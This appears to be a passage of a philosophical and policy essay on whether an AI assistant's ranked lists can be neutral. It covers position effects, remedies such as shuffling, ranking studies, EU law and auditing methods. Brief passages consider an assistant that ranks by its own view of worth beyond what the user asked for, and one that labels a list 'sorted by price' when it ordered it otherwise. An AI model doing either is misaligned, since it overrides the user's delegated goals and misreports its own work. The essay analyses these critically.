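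Patten's reasons for neutrality apply only partly to ordered lists. He considers a local authority that builds an expensive lacrosse facility out of general taxes and provides nothing comparable for other interests. The authority can't defend itself by saying that anyone is free to take up lacrosse, because people have an interest in pursuing the aims they actually have, which Patten calls self-determination. He objects that the scheme denies people a fair opportunity for self-determination by spending their money on someone else's sport. Ordering a list spends no tax money, and Patten says that his fairness argument doesn't apply to individuals as it does to governments. But his point about actual aims still applies, so "Greek is open to everyone" is a poor answer to a user who asked for something cheap and nearby.

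This reply to the argument from position concedes that an assistant ranking by the user's criteria isn't free of values, because it treats the pursuit of her actual aims as important. Patten makes the same concession about neutrality, which he describes as "downstream" of a value that isn't itself neutral, so he isn't embarrassed when critics point this out. A defender of instrumental ranking can agree that it promotes self-determination and still deny that it is a way of promoting Greek.

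### Whose preference is it?

The simplest reply to the argument is that the promoted value is the user's own. She wanted to save money before she saw any list, and sorting by price helps her do it. Sunstein (2024) says a GPS promotes human agency rather than undermining it. He thinks ethical objections to nudges become much weaker when the aim is to make life easier to navigate, at least if we trust the people who claim to have that aim.

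This works well when the user has a settled goal and lacks a fact. Hausman's example is Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. She wanted wine and didn't want poison, so we can see that she made a mistake without a theory of her true self. A user who doesn't know about the bus fares to the quiz is in a similar position.

The reply is weaker when the list helps create the preference, as the default does for Sunstein's Mary, who is happy with whichever health plan she gets. Hausman thinks many employees form their views about retirement plans in the same way, and would probably give reasons for whichever view they had. Similarly, a user who chooses Greek because it was listed first may later explain the choice by saying she had always meant to read Homer.

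Sunstein (2024) raises this difficulty for his own standard. He asks whether to go by people's judgments before a nudge or after it, and what to do if the way the options were presented has constructed their preferences. He thinks welfare is what ultimately matters and people's own judgments are a good but imperfect test of it. That may be a reasonable view for a government. But an assistant that orders options by a view of the user's welfare that she hasn't given it goes beyond instrumental ranking, because it can no longer say that it is only serving her goals.

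The reply therefore justifies only part of the order. The user wanted to save money before she saw the list, so a list that favours cheap courses promotes her own goal. If she had no preference between Greek and pottery, the assistant can't justify putting one of them first on the same grounds.

For choices like these, Hausman proposes using rules of thumb about prudence that he thinks hold for most people, though not all, such as saving for retirement and eating healthy food. Displaying healthier dishes more prominently will do little harm and will probably benefit many people, even though nobody can tell whom. A few such rules might apply to evening classes; for instance, most people should avoid a class that ends after the last bus. But no rule of thumb about prudence determines whether to prefer studying Homer or working with clay.

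### Foreseen, intended and requested

Another reply is that foreseeing an effect isn't the same as intending it. A dentist foresees that an injection will hurt but doesn't give it in order to hurt anyone. One can test an assistant's intention by supposing that position had no effect on choice. An assistant that sorted courses by price at the user's request would still have done what it set out to do, but one that put Greek first to get more students to read Homer would have failed.

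The contrast is less sharp than that, because ordered lists are supposed to influence people. The user asks for the cheapest courses first so that she can read about those and skip the rest. Anyone who designs such a list intends the order to direct her attention, but need not intend her to choose the first of two nearly equal courses merely because it is first.

Intention matters a good deal to Hausman, who discussed nudges in an earlier essay with Brynn Welch that Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* Hausman and Welch argue that shaping other people's choices must be permissible when it can't be avoided, but that deliberate shaping still imposes one agent's will on another, even when the choice would have been just as flawed without it. On this view, putting Greek first out of love for Homer is worse than putting it first because the list is alphabetical, even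 if the same number of people take the class either way.

Their main concern is a person's control over how she chooses, as Gingerich (2015) also reports in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*. They imagine a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. If this worked, they think it might threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has at least made a choice, though from a restricted set of options. A list sorted by price is much less troubling than a subliminal message because the user can see the prices, but the extra pull of first place is harder for her to notice.

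Not intending an effect also doesn't remove all responsibility for it. A drug company doesn't intend its pills to cause nausea, but it has to find out how often they do and tell patients. A company whose assistant makes lists for millions of people can be expected to take a similar interest in the lists' side effects.

One could also reply that the user asked to be influenced. This is convincing if she said "cheapest first", because she chose the rule and can check that the assistant followed it, but less so if she asked "What evening courses are there?", which isn't a request for a ranking. Even in the first case, she agreed to let price guide her and may not know how much being listed first adds to an option's influence. The readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment seldom identified the books that the chatbot had promoted through position alone.

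Hausman and Welch suggest comparing the influence with what would have happened otherwise. If the user would have read the college's alphabetical list, ancient Greek would have come first there too, so the assistant has not made her choice more arbitrary. If she would have asked three friends, who would have mentioned different courses, the assistant may have made it more arbitrary.

### From influence to paternalism

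Thaler and Sunstein drew a bolder conclusion from the cafeteria. They wrote in a 2003 paper that "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided", so the useful question is which form to choose. Someone could argue similarly that an assistant has to promote something and may as well promote what is worthwhile.

Kelly objects that Thaler and Sunstein conflate influence with paternalism. He accepts that people who arrange choices can't avoid influencing them, but argues that it doesn't follow that they can't avoid paternalism. By Thaler and Sunstein's own definition, a policy is paternalistic only if it aims to influence people's choices in a way that makes them better off. A director who arranges the food to maximise her bribes influences the students without that aim.

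Good intentions don't make paternalism unavoidable either. Kelly imagines a director in Ohio who can put one of two dishes at the front of the line. Chilean sea bass with greens is better for her customers' health, but egg salad on homemade bread doesn't have to travel as far, and Kelly stipulates that this environmental benefit outweighs the health benefit. If she puts the egg salad first for that reason, she means well and knowingly influences her customers, but she isn't acting paternalistically, because she isn't doing it for their sake. Kelly adds that some of Thaler and Sunstein's own proposals are like this. Presuming consent to organ donation, for example, mainly helps people who need transplants, not the people whose choice it influences.

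Kelly argues that evidence about framing shows how people respond to an arrangement but not what standard to use when choosing one. So experiments on position can't show whether an assistant should rank by worth or by the user's criteria. The case for using the user's criteria has to come from moral argument, such as the argument that an assistant has discretion only over what the user has delegated to it.

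Kelly also considers an argument on Thaler and Sunstein's behalf, that people with power over others' choices have a duty to use it for those people's benefit. He expects utilitarians to reply that a planner should benefit everyone, including people who aren't making the choice. A special duty to the person choosing is easier to defend for an assistant than for a public planner, because a particular person has asked the assistant for help. But she asked for help with her own goals, so this is a better argument for following her criteria than for overruling them.

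### A lead of 0.02

These replies deal with influence that follows from the user's goals, but not with the extra advantage that first place gives an option that is barely ahead. Suppose that in the choice model introduced earlier, course A is more appealing than course B by 0.02, and first place adds 0.7. If A comes first, users choose it with probability exp(0.72) / (exp(0.72) + 1), or 67%. If it comes second, the probability is exp(0.02) / (exp(0.02) + exp(0.7)), or 34%.

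| | Choose A | Choose B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position has no effect | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| A comes first | 67% | 33% |
| B comes first | 34% | 66% |

Without a position effect, A would be one point ahead. Sorting the courses increases that lead to more than 34 points, and whichever course the assistant puts first gains a third of all choices compared with coming second. If each pound on the price lowers a course's appeal by 0.02, as in the earlier example, the order and the larger lead it produces depend on a difference in appeal worth £1.

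The result depends on the size of the bonus for first place. With a bonus of 0.38, roughly what the book experiment implied, people would choose A 60% of the time when it is listed first and 41% when it is listed second, so the order would decide about 19 choices in 100. With any bonus, though, a ranking shows which option is ahead but not by how much, so an option that leads by 0.02 gets the same place and the same bonus as one that leads by 2.

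If the model is taken to describe users with different tastes, the order affects only the choices of those for whom the two courses differ by less than the bonus, which is worth £35 here. About half of these users are better suited to A and half to B, so whichever course comes first, about 17% of all users take it although the other would have suited them better. They lose the equivalent of about £17 each on average, assuming that coming first has no benefit of its own, such as saving them effort.

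So users as a group lose almost the same amount with either order, but a third of the potential students for Greek or pottery depends on which order is used. This is a reason not to judge an order only by how well it serves users on average, since that average would hardly reflect the effect on the pursuits themselves.

### Who answers for the gap?

The answer depends on where the lead came from. In the swing-weighting example, the user said that the shorter journey mattered two-thirds as much to her as the lower price, which put the quiz about £5 ahead of Greek. Greek would have caught up only if she had said nine-tenths, so a small change in her answer wouldn't have reversed the order. She is responsible for the quiz coming first, just as she would be if she had sorted the courses herself. But if the assistant gives her only the ranking, without showing how close the courses are, it is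 partly responsible for the size of the quiz's advantage.

Now suppose she gave no weights, and the assistant weighted price and travel time equally on the worst-to-best scale. Greek then comes out about £2 ahead of the other two courses. But she never said the criteria were equal, and other scales that fit her words just as well put the quiz or pottery first. She can't be responsible for the order, because she didn't make the decision that produced it and probably doesn't know there was one to make.

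If another method would have fit the user's request equally well but reversed the order, whoever chose the method is responsible for the result. This will usually be the company that built the assistant, even if no employee considered the question and the model learned the method in training.

The same is true of tie-breaking rules. If two courses tie and the assistant lists them alphabetically, nobody has judged one to be worth more, so the order is neutral in aim and justification. But if a million users see the same tied pair, a bonus of 0.7 gives the course listed first about 336,000 more students than it would have had in second place. The company can predict this effect, and the rule favors the same course for every user. The order would no longer be neutral in aim if the company kept the rule because of which courses it benefits.

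Answering for an order can mean being able to say why one course came first and not presenting an arbitrary rule as the user's preference. It needn't imply guilt. This standard isn't too demanding, since a librarian meets it just by shelving books in an order everyone can see is alphabetical. An assistant fails to meet it if two courses have tied and it says "Here are the best matches for you."

When an order depends on the assistant's own scaling or tie-breaking, it isn't fully instrumental, though it isn't perfectionist either unless the method reflects a view about worth. For example, a user's criteria may put three courses ahead of twenty others, while the assistant's method decides which of the three comes first. The defense that the ranking promotes the user's own values then applies to the selection of those three courses, but not to their order.

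### Present goals and unfinished ones

Instrumental ranking might promote a value even if the user's criteria determined the whole order. Because it helps people pursue their current goals, it may favour efficiency over rethinking those goals.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes a version of this argument about major decisions, such as choosing a career. It begins with the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between three ways of entering a new life. A person opts when she knowingly faces a choice that will change her and that she may not be able to undo. She converts when coercion pushes her into a new outlook. She drifts when she takes a series of small steps without noticing where they lead. The distinction concerns only how a person enters a life, so she can drift into one she loves.

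People facing a major decision often don't yet know what they want, and may have to live with a choice for some time before they understand its value. Ji argues that when an AI system ranks such a person's options, it can make her future look settled when it isn't. She sees one path described as "best" or "most suitable" and doesn't notice that the ranking depends on an idea of success she never examined. She appears to have chosen, but has become less able to form, question and revise her own aims. Ji thinks the risk is greatest for people who have no trusted advisers and couldn't easily recover from a mistake.

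This differs from value capture, in which a simple measure replaces a rich value that someone already has. Ji is concerned with people whose values are still taking shape. Choosing an evening course is rarely a major decision, but it can lead to one. A user might take Greek because it was first on a list, sign up for the second year because she had finished the first, and eventually leave her job to study classics, without ever asking herself whether she wanted to be a classicist.

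Ji argues philosophically and does not measure whether ranked lists make people less likely to revise their goals. Such lists could also make people more likely to revise them, because people often find out what they want by seeing what is available and what it costs. A user who asked for the cheapest course may see in an instrumental list, ranked by price, that pottery is 15 minutes away and realise that she cares more about getting home early than about saving £50.

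The argument also applies to ranking by worth. Putting the course the assistant considers most valuable first makes the user's future look just as settled, by a standard she may not share. If Ji is right, the problem is giving a single ranking, on any basis, to someone who is still working out what she wants.

Not every assistant should encourage users to rethink their goals. Many people consider such reflection an important part of a good life, but others are content with their aims, and Patten's idea of self-determination protects the pursuit of those aims as they stand. An assistant that wouldn't sort the courses by price until the user had considered what she wanted from her evenings would be promoting reflection, which she hadn't asked for either. The case for asking about her goals is stronger when she says she is unsure what she wants, or when the choice would be hard to reverse.

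## Can an order be made neutral, and at what cost?

An assistant with no good reason to list Greek above pottery can avoid judging between them, for example by shuffling the courses or letting the user sort them. Each method addresses a different source of influence, but the user still reads one course first.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
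| Random order | Any lasting advantage for one course | The pull of first place on each user | Good options may end up far down, and the list changes every time |
| Rotation across users | The same, in exactly equal shares | The same pull, and which course follows which | Someone has to keep count across users |
| Alphabetical order | The assistant's discretion | A permanent advantage for early letters | Sellers can choose names to suit |
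| Tiers, shuffled inside | False precision about close options | The pull within a tier, and a cut-off between tiers | Someone has to set the cut-off |
| A table the user sorts | The assistant's control of the final order | The starting order and the choice of columns | Effort, and it fails when a device reads the answer aloud |
| Asking for weights | Guesses about trade-offs | The pull of first place | A question before the answer |
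| Stating criteria and tie-breaks | The false impression that the whole order is the user's | The pull of first place | A sentence or two |

### Shuffling and rotating

Suppose Greek and pottery are equally appealing on average, and first place carries the bonus of 0.7 used earlier. A user then has a 67% chance of choosing whichever course she sees first. If the assistant always lists Greek first, 670,000 out of a million users take Greek. If it tosses a coin for each user, the total falls to 500,000, made up of 67% of the half who see Greek first and 33% of the half who see it second.

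With the coin toss, each user is still twice as likely to take the first course as the second, and about 17% of users still take a course when the other would have suited them better. The only change is that, over many tosses, Greek gains as many of these users as pottery does.

Random order slightly favors an option that is much weaker than the other. In the same model, a course that 12% of users would choose if position had no effect is chosen by about 14% under random order, because it gains more when it comes first than it loses when it comes second. Telling users that the order is random may not reduce the effect of position, since it didn't for Fong and colleagues' participants.

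Ordinary software should do the shuffling, because language models have their own position biases. Telling them to ignore position had little effect in the mock shop.

Rotation can give each option an exactly equal share of first places, while shuffling evens them out only over many users. For statewide offices, California draws a random alphabet once to order the candidates, then moves the top name to the bottom in each successive assembly district. Each candidate is therefore listed first in about the same number of districts.

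Simple rotation, though, favors an option listed right after one that nobody wants. Suppose the list is pebble counting, Greek, pottery, quiz, and the top course moves to the bottom for each new user. Each course leads a quarter of the time, but nobody wants to count pebbles, so users choose among the other three. Greek comes first among those three in two of the four orders, because it is next in line when pebble counting leads. Pottery and the quiz come first in one each. On a ballot, the candidate listed after a name that no voter takes seriously could get the same advantage. Using all 24 orders equally often avoids this.

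### Alphabets and tiers

Anyone can check an alphabetical order, and the assistant can't influence it once the names are fixed. But it puts the same course first for every user, and providers can choose names that move their courses up the list. For example, the quiz league could overtake ancient Greek by calling its course "All-Round Quizzing".

The costs of these orders can be compared for the user who gave swing weights. By her weights, Greek is about £5 worse than the quiz and pottery about £17 worse. In the extreme case where she always takes the first course listed, an order that follows her weights costs her nothing. Alphabetical order costs her about £5, because Greek comes first, and shuffling all three costs her about £7 on average. Shuffling only the quiz and Greek, with pottery kept below them, costs her less than £3 on average.

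Tiers can give close options an equal chance with little loss to the user, but someone has to decide what counts as close. If the assistant treats courses within £12 of each other as tied, Greek ties with both the quiz and pottery, but the quiz and pottery don't tie. No set of tiers can match all three comparisons. The assistant has to either separate two courses it considers tied or group two it doesn't, and whether pottery goes at the top or the bottom depends on that choice.

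### Letting the user do the ordering

A sortable table lets the user try several orders and see how much the ranking depends on the criterion. But sorting by one column gives that criterion strict priority over the others. The quiz comes first by price and pottery by travel time, so Greek, the compromise, never comes first, even for a user whose weights favour it. The assistant also chooses the columns, and a user who never sorts the table sees only its initial order.

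Asking the user for her weights solves the problem of the compromise. The assistant can also skip the question and tell her which weights favour which course: "The quiz is best if saving a minute is worth less than £1 to you, pottery if it's worth more than £1.20, and Greek in between." One course still has to come first, but she can see what the choice depends on. With ten courses and five criteria, this would be unreadable, and the assistant would do better to ask a question or two.

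Whichever method the assistant uses, it can state the rule, for example "Cheapest first, with ties in random order." This may not change what people choose, since even a "Sponsored" label made little difference in the book experiment. Stating the rule mainly helps by letting the user object to it or ask for another. But a model can write "sorted by price" above a list it arranged some other way. If ordinary software sorts the list, the stated rule is the one that produced the order, and the user can check it against the prices.

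### What is lost when order ignores preferences

Random order seems to do little harm when there are only three courses, because the user can read them all. Greminger's *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2021) estimated the loss from random order in longer lists, using the Expedia data that Ursu had analysed. The figures here come from its March 2026 revision.

Greminger modelled customers moving down a page of hotels. At each step a customer can scroll to the next hotel, click on one she has already seen, book one she has clicked on, or leave. He estimates that revealing another hotel bothers customers only as much as losing two cents. People still stop early, because the next hotel is unlikely to be one they would book, so what they find depends on which hotels are near the top.

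He then simulated Expedia's own ranking at the time, an order he designed to maximise customers' benefit, and another he designed to maximise the platform's revenue. He compared each with a random order, which he calls a neutral benchmark.

| Change compared with random order | Expedia's ranking | Built for customers | Built for revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookings | +1.8% | +12.1% | +9.8% |
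| Average price of a booking | −0.4% | −5.5% | +0.7% |
| Platform revenue | +1.4% | +5.9% | +10.5% |
| Benefit per customer who books | +$2.15 | +$12.20 | +$9.30 |
| Benefit per customer who searches | +$0.02 | +$0.11 | +$0.08 |

On these estimates, random order costs people who book about $12 each compared with the order built for them. The average hotel in the shuffled lists charged $172 a night, so the loss is noticeable but modest. Averaged over everyone who searches, the loss is 11 cents, because most people don't book.

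The loss arises because random order puts hotels that few people want in the top places. In the shuffled lists, appealing hotels gained the most from moving up, and cheaper hotels gained more than expensive ones with similar features. Moving up one place increased bookings about 80% less for a hotel near the top of the price range than for one near the bottom.

The order built for revenue gave customers about three-quarters of the benefit of the order built for them. The platform earns nothing when people leave without booking, so it also benefits from showing them hotels they like. An order designed for commissions can therefore serve users better than a neutral one, and a user's satisfaction with a list is poor evidence of the motive behind it. But Greminger assumes that the platform takes the same percentage of every booking, and he leaves out paid placements. If the Greek school pays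 ten times the commission of the pottery studio, an order built for revenue could serve users less well.

Working from the same data, Compiani and his co-authors (2023) argue instead that a platform maximising its immediate revenue should favour high-margin products, which puts it in conflict with its customers. According to Greminger, the revenue-maximising order in their model substantially lowers customers' benefit. In their model, customers see the whole list at once but clicking on a hotel takes more effort the lower it appears, whereas in his they have to scroll to discover lower hotels. His model reproduces the fall in bookings down the page better than a model of their type does, though it fits clicks less well. Both papers propose orders that would be better than Expedia's for customers and revenue alike, so they disagree mainly about how much a platform could gain by harming its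 customers.

Greminger's "built for customers" order is only partly instrumental ranking, because he gives all customers the same weights for price, stars and reviews, apart from random differences in taste that the platform can't see. The $12 therefore measures the value of putting generally appealing hotels first. An order that followed each person's own criteria might add more.

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer replaced a single bestseller order with personalised ones. Personalisation made people search and buy more. The researchers inferred from the rankings that the retailer seemed to give some weight to profit. They estimate that personalisation still left customers better off, and argue that retailers generally have a reason to serve customers well, because doing so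 keeps them coming back.

More purchases alone don't show that people got what they wanted, and the estimated benefit comes from a model of how they search. The experiment also used preferences that a retailer inferred from behaviour, not criteria that users stated. Still, it is evidence against treating one order for everyone as a harmless default. A bestseller order isn't neutral between products either, since a product at the top sells more partly because of its position, and those sales help keep it there.

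For an assistant choosing from 2,000 evening courses, these results favour using the user's criteria to pick the shortlist and shuffling only the courses that meet those criteria equally well. A full shuffle would give every course an equal chance of being listed first, including hundreds that are too expensive or too far away for her.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's most relevant rules on rankings require disclosure or restrain favouritism, but they don't require a neutral order.

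| Rule | What it requires | Position of chatbots in late October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 | Disclose the main parameters behind a ranking | In force, and probably covers chatbots that count as search engines |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | State the main parameters of a recommender system in the terms and conditions | In force for online platforms, but not for search engines |
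| Digital Services Act, duties of the largest services | Assess systemic risks, have a yearly outside audit and offer recommendations without profiling | Due to apply to ChatGPT by January 2027 |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | Don't rank one's own products above similar ones from others | In force, but only for services of designated "gatekeepers" |

Article 27 seems written for the problem of ordered lists. It says the parameters must explain why a service suggests certain information and must include the "most significant" criteria, in the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. An assistant that followed it would have to publish something like "price counts most, then distance". Platforms must also describe any options users have for changing the parameters.

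But the law firm Freshfields points out that this duty doesn't apply to search engines, and on 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as one. According to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months to meet the extra duties for very large services. The Mondaq commentary *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* lists transparency about recommender systems among those duties, so lawyers may still argue over how much OpenAI has to disclose.

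The designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that much of what people do in ChatGPT involves no search, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself. They think it might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess anyway. The DSA therefore covers a list of evening courses that ChatGPT finds online more clearly than one it writes from memory, although the user may not be able to tell which she got.

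Vermeulen and Lemoine also argue that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects and ranks its sources. The risks include harm to elections, public health and minors. Repeatedly recommending the same two parties to voters could plausibly count as a risk to elections, but ranking Homer above pottery almost certainly poses no systemic risk.

According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, a designated service that uses recommender systems has to offer an option without profiling. This could help some users by preventing a note from an old conversation from reordering today's list. But an order without profiling still isn't neutral, because the company has to rank by something else.

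The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 requires search engines to disclose how they rank results. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the regulation is meant to benefit sellers, but users could read the disclosures too. The Commission has proposed repealing it as part of the Digital Omnibus package. According to ProMarket (2026), the Commission reasons that the Digital Services Act has made much of the regulation redundant. That reasoning is weak for search engines, since Article 27 of the Act doesn't cover them. If the repeal goes through without a replacement, a service like ChatGPT could lose its clearest duty to disclose how it ranks.

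The repeal had not become law by late October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on their position on the package, but negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come. The European Commission proposes to keep its non-binding guidelines on ranking transparency even if the regulation is repealed.

The regulation also makes platforms disclose when they treat some sellers, including themselves, differently from others. A joint paper in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, says this disclosure helps authorities detect favouritism. Some of the paper's signatories have received a notable number of complaints and tip-offs about such treatment.

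The Digital Markets Act bans some of this favouritism, but it binds only gatekeepers, and the Commission hadn't designated OpenAI as one by early September 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that the Act has no separate category for generative AI, but because it regulates search engines, they think a designation no longer looks far-fetched. Until then, the self-preferencing ban wouldn't stop ChatGPT from recommending OpenAI's own coding agent first.

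### Eight parties at a time

A German court has gone further than these rules and required a public body to change how it displayed options. In May 2019, shortly before the European elections, a court in Cologne banned the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice tool run by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, until the agency revised it. DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019) reports that the small party Volt had brought the case.

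Users of the tool could compare their answers with at most eight parties at once. The court held that this disadvantaged smaller and less familiar parties and breached their constitutional right to equal opportunities. The agency had said it couldn't modify the software to include significantly more parties, but the court found this "not sufficiently credible", according to DW.

Shuffling the eight parties wouldn't have met the court's objection, because a fair order among the parties on the screen doesn't help those left off it. An assistant that names three courses out of 2,000 raises the same issue on a larger scale. But the agency is a public body with duties to political parties, and an evening class has no constitutional right to equal opportunities. The ruling doesn't settle the harder case of a private chatbot that gives voting advice.

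### How to audit a list

An auditor checking whether an assistant's order is neutral has to find out what determines the order and, separately, how much the order affects users.

The audit of the assistant needs no human participants. The auditor keeps the request fixed ("something cheap and not far away") and gives the assistant the same three course descriptions in all six possible orders, perhaps 50 times each because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If the assistant puts Greek at the top of its list much more often when the Greek description comes first, the input order is affecting the result.

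Next, the auditor can swap the prices and travel times of pottery and Greek. If the assistant ranks only by those criteria, the two should trade places. If Greek stays where it was, the assistant is responding to something else about Greek. The swap is a practical substitute for changing the assistant's values, which usually only its developer can do. An unchanged ranking doesn't prove perfectionism, since the model may have seen Greek recommended more often in training. The auditor should also compare how the assistant describes the options.

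To measure the effect on users, the auditor randomly shows one group a list with Greek first and another group the same list with Greek second. The wording has to be identical. Suppose 50% would choose Greek in second place and 60% in first. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.6. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The result is about 385 people per group.

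Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 per group. If position matters as much as the book experiment implied (59% in first place against 41% in second), about 120 per group would be enough.

The effect of position is harder to measure far down a list. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) estimates how long an experiment would take on a marketplace where customers look for professionals to hire, assuming that position caused half the observed difference in contacts between neighbouring places. Contacts fell steeply from one place to the next near the top. Around tenth place they barely differed, so the researchers concluded that they couldn't measure the effect there accurately in a reasonable time. An auditor with limited money should start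 with the first few places.

Once the auditor knows the position effect, she can use it to check other lists without running a new experiment on each. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) shows how to adjust results for this effect when testing whether a ranking is biased against a group. Suppose a course gets 1.2 times as many enrolments in first place as in second. If Greek is first with 300 students and pottery is second with 260, the adjusted figure for Greek is 300/1.2, or 250. That is below pottery's 260, so a list presented as ranking courses by popularity has the two in the wrong order. If the list were presented as following price and distance, the enrolments wouldn't show a mistake, and the auditor would have to go back to the numbers she swapped.

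Outsiders can run the first part of this audit on any public chatbot, and they can recruit volunteers for the second. Only the company can see how real users respond to its lists. That should begin to change for ChatGPT in the EU in 2027, when researchers vetted by regulators will be able to request data under the Digital Services Act. They will have to show that their research helps detect or understand a systemic risk, which should be easier for lists of political parties than for lists of evening courses.
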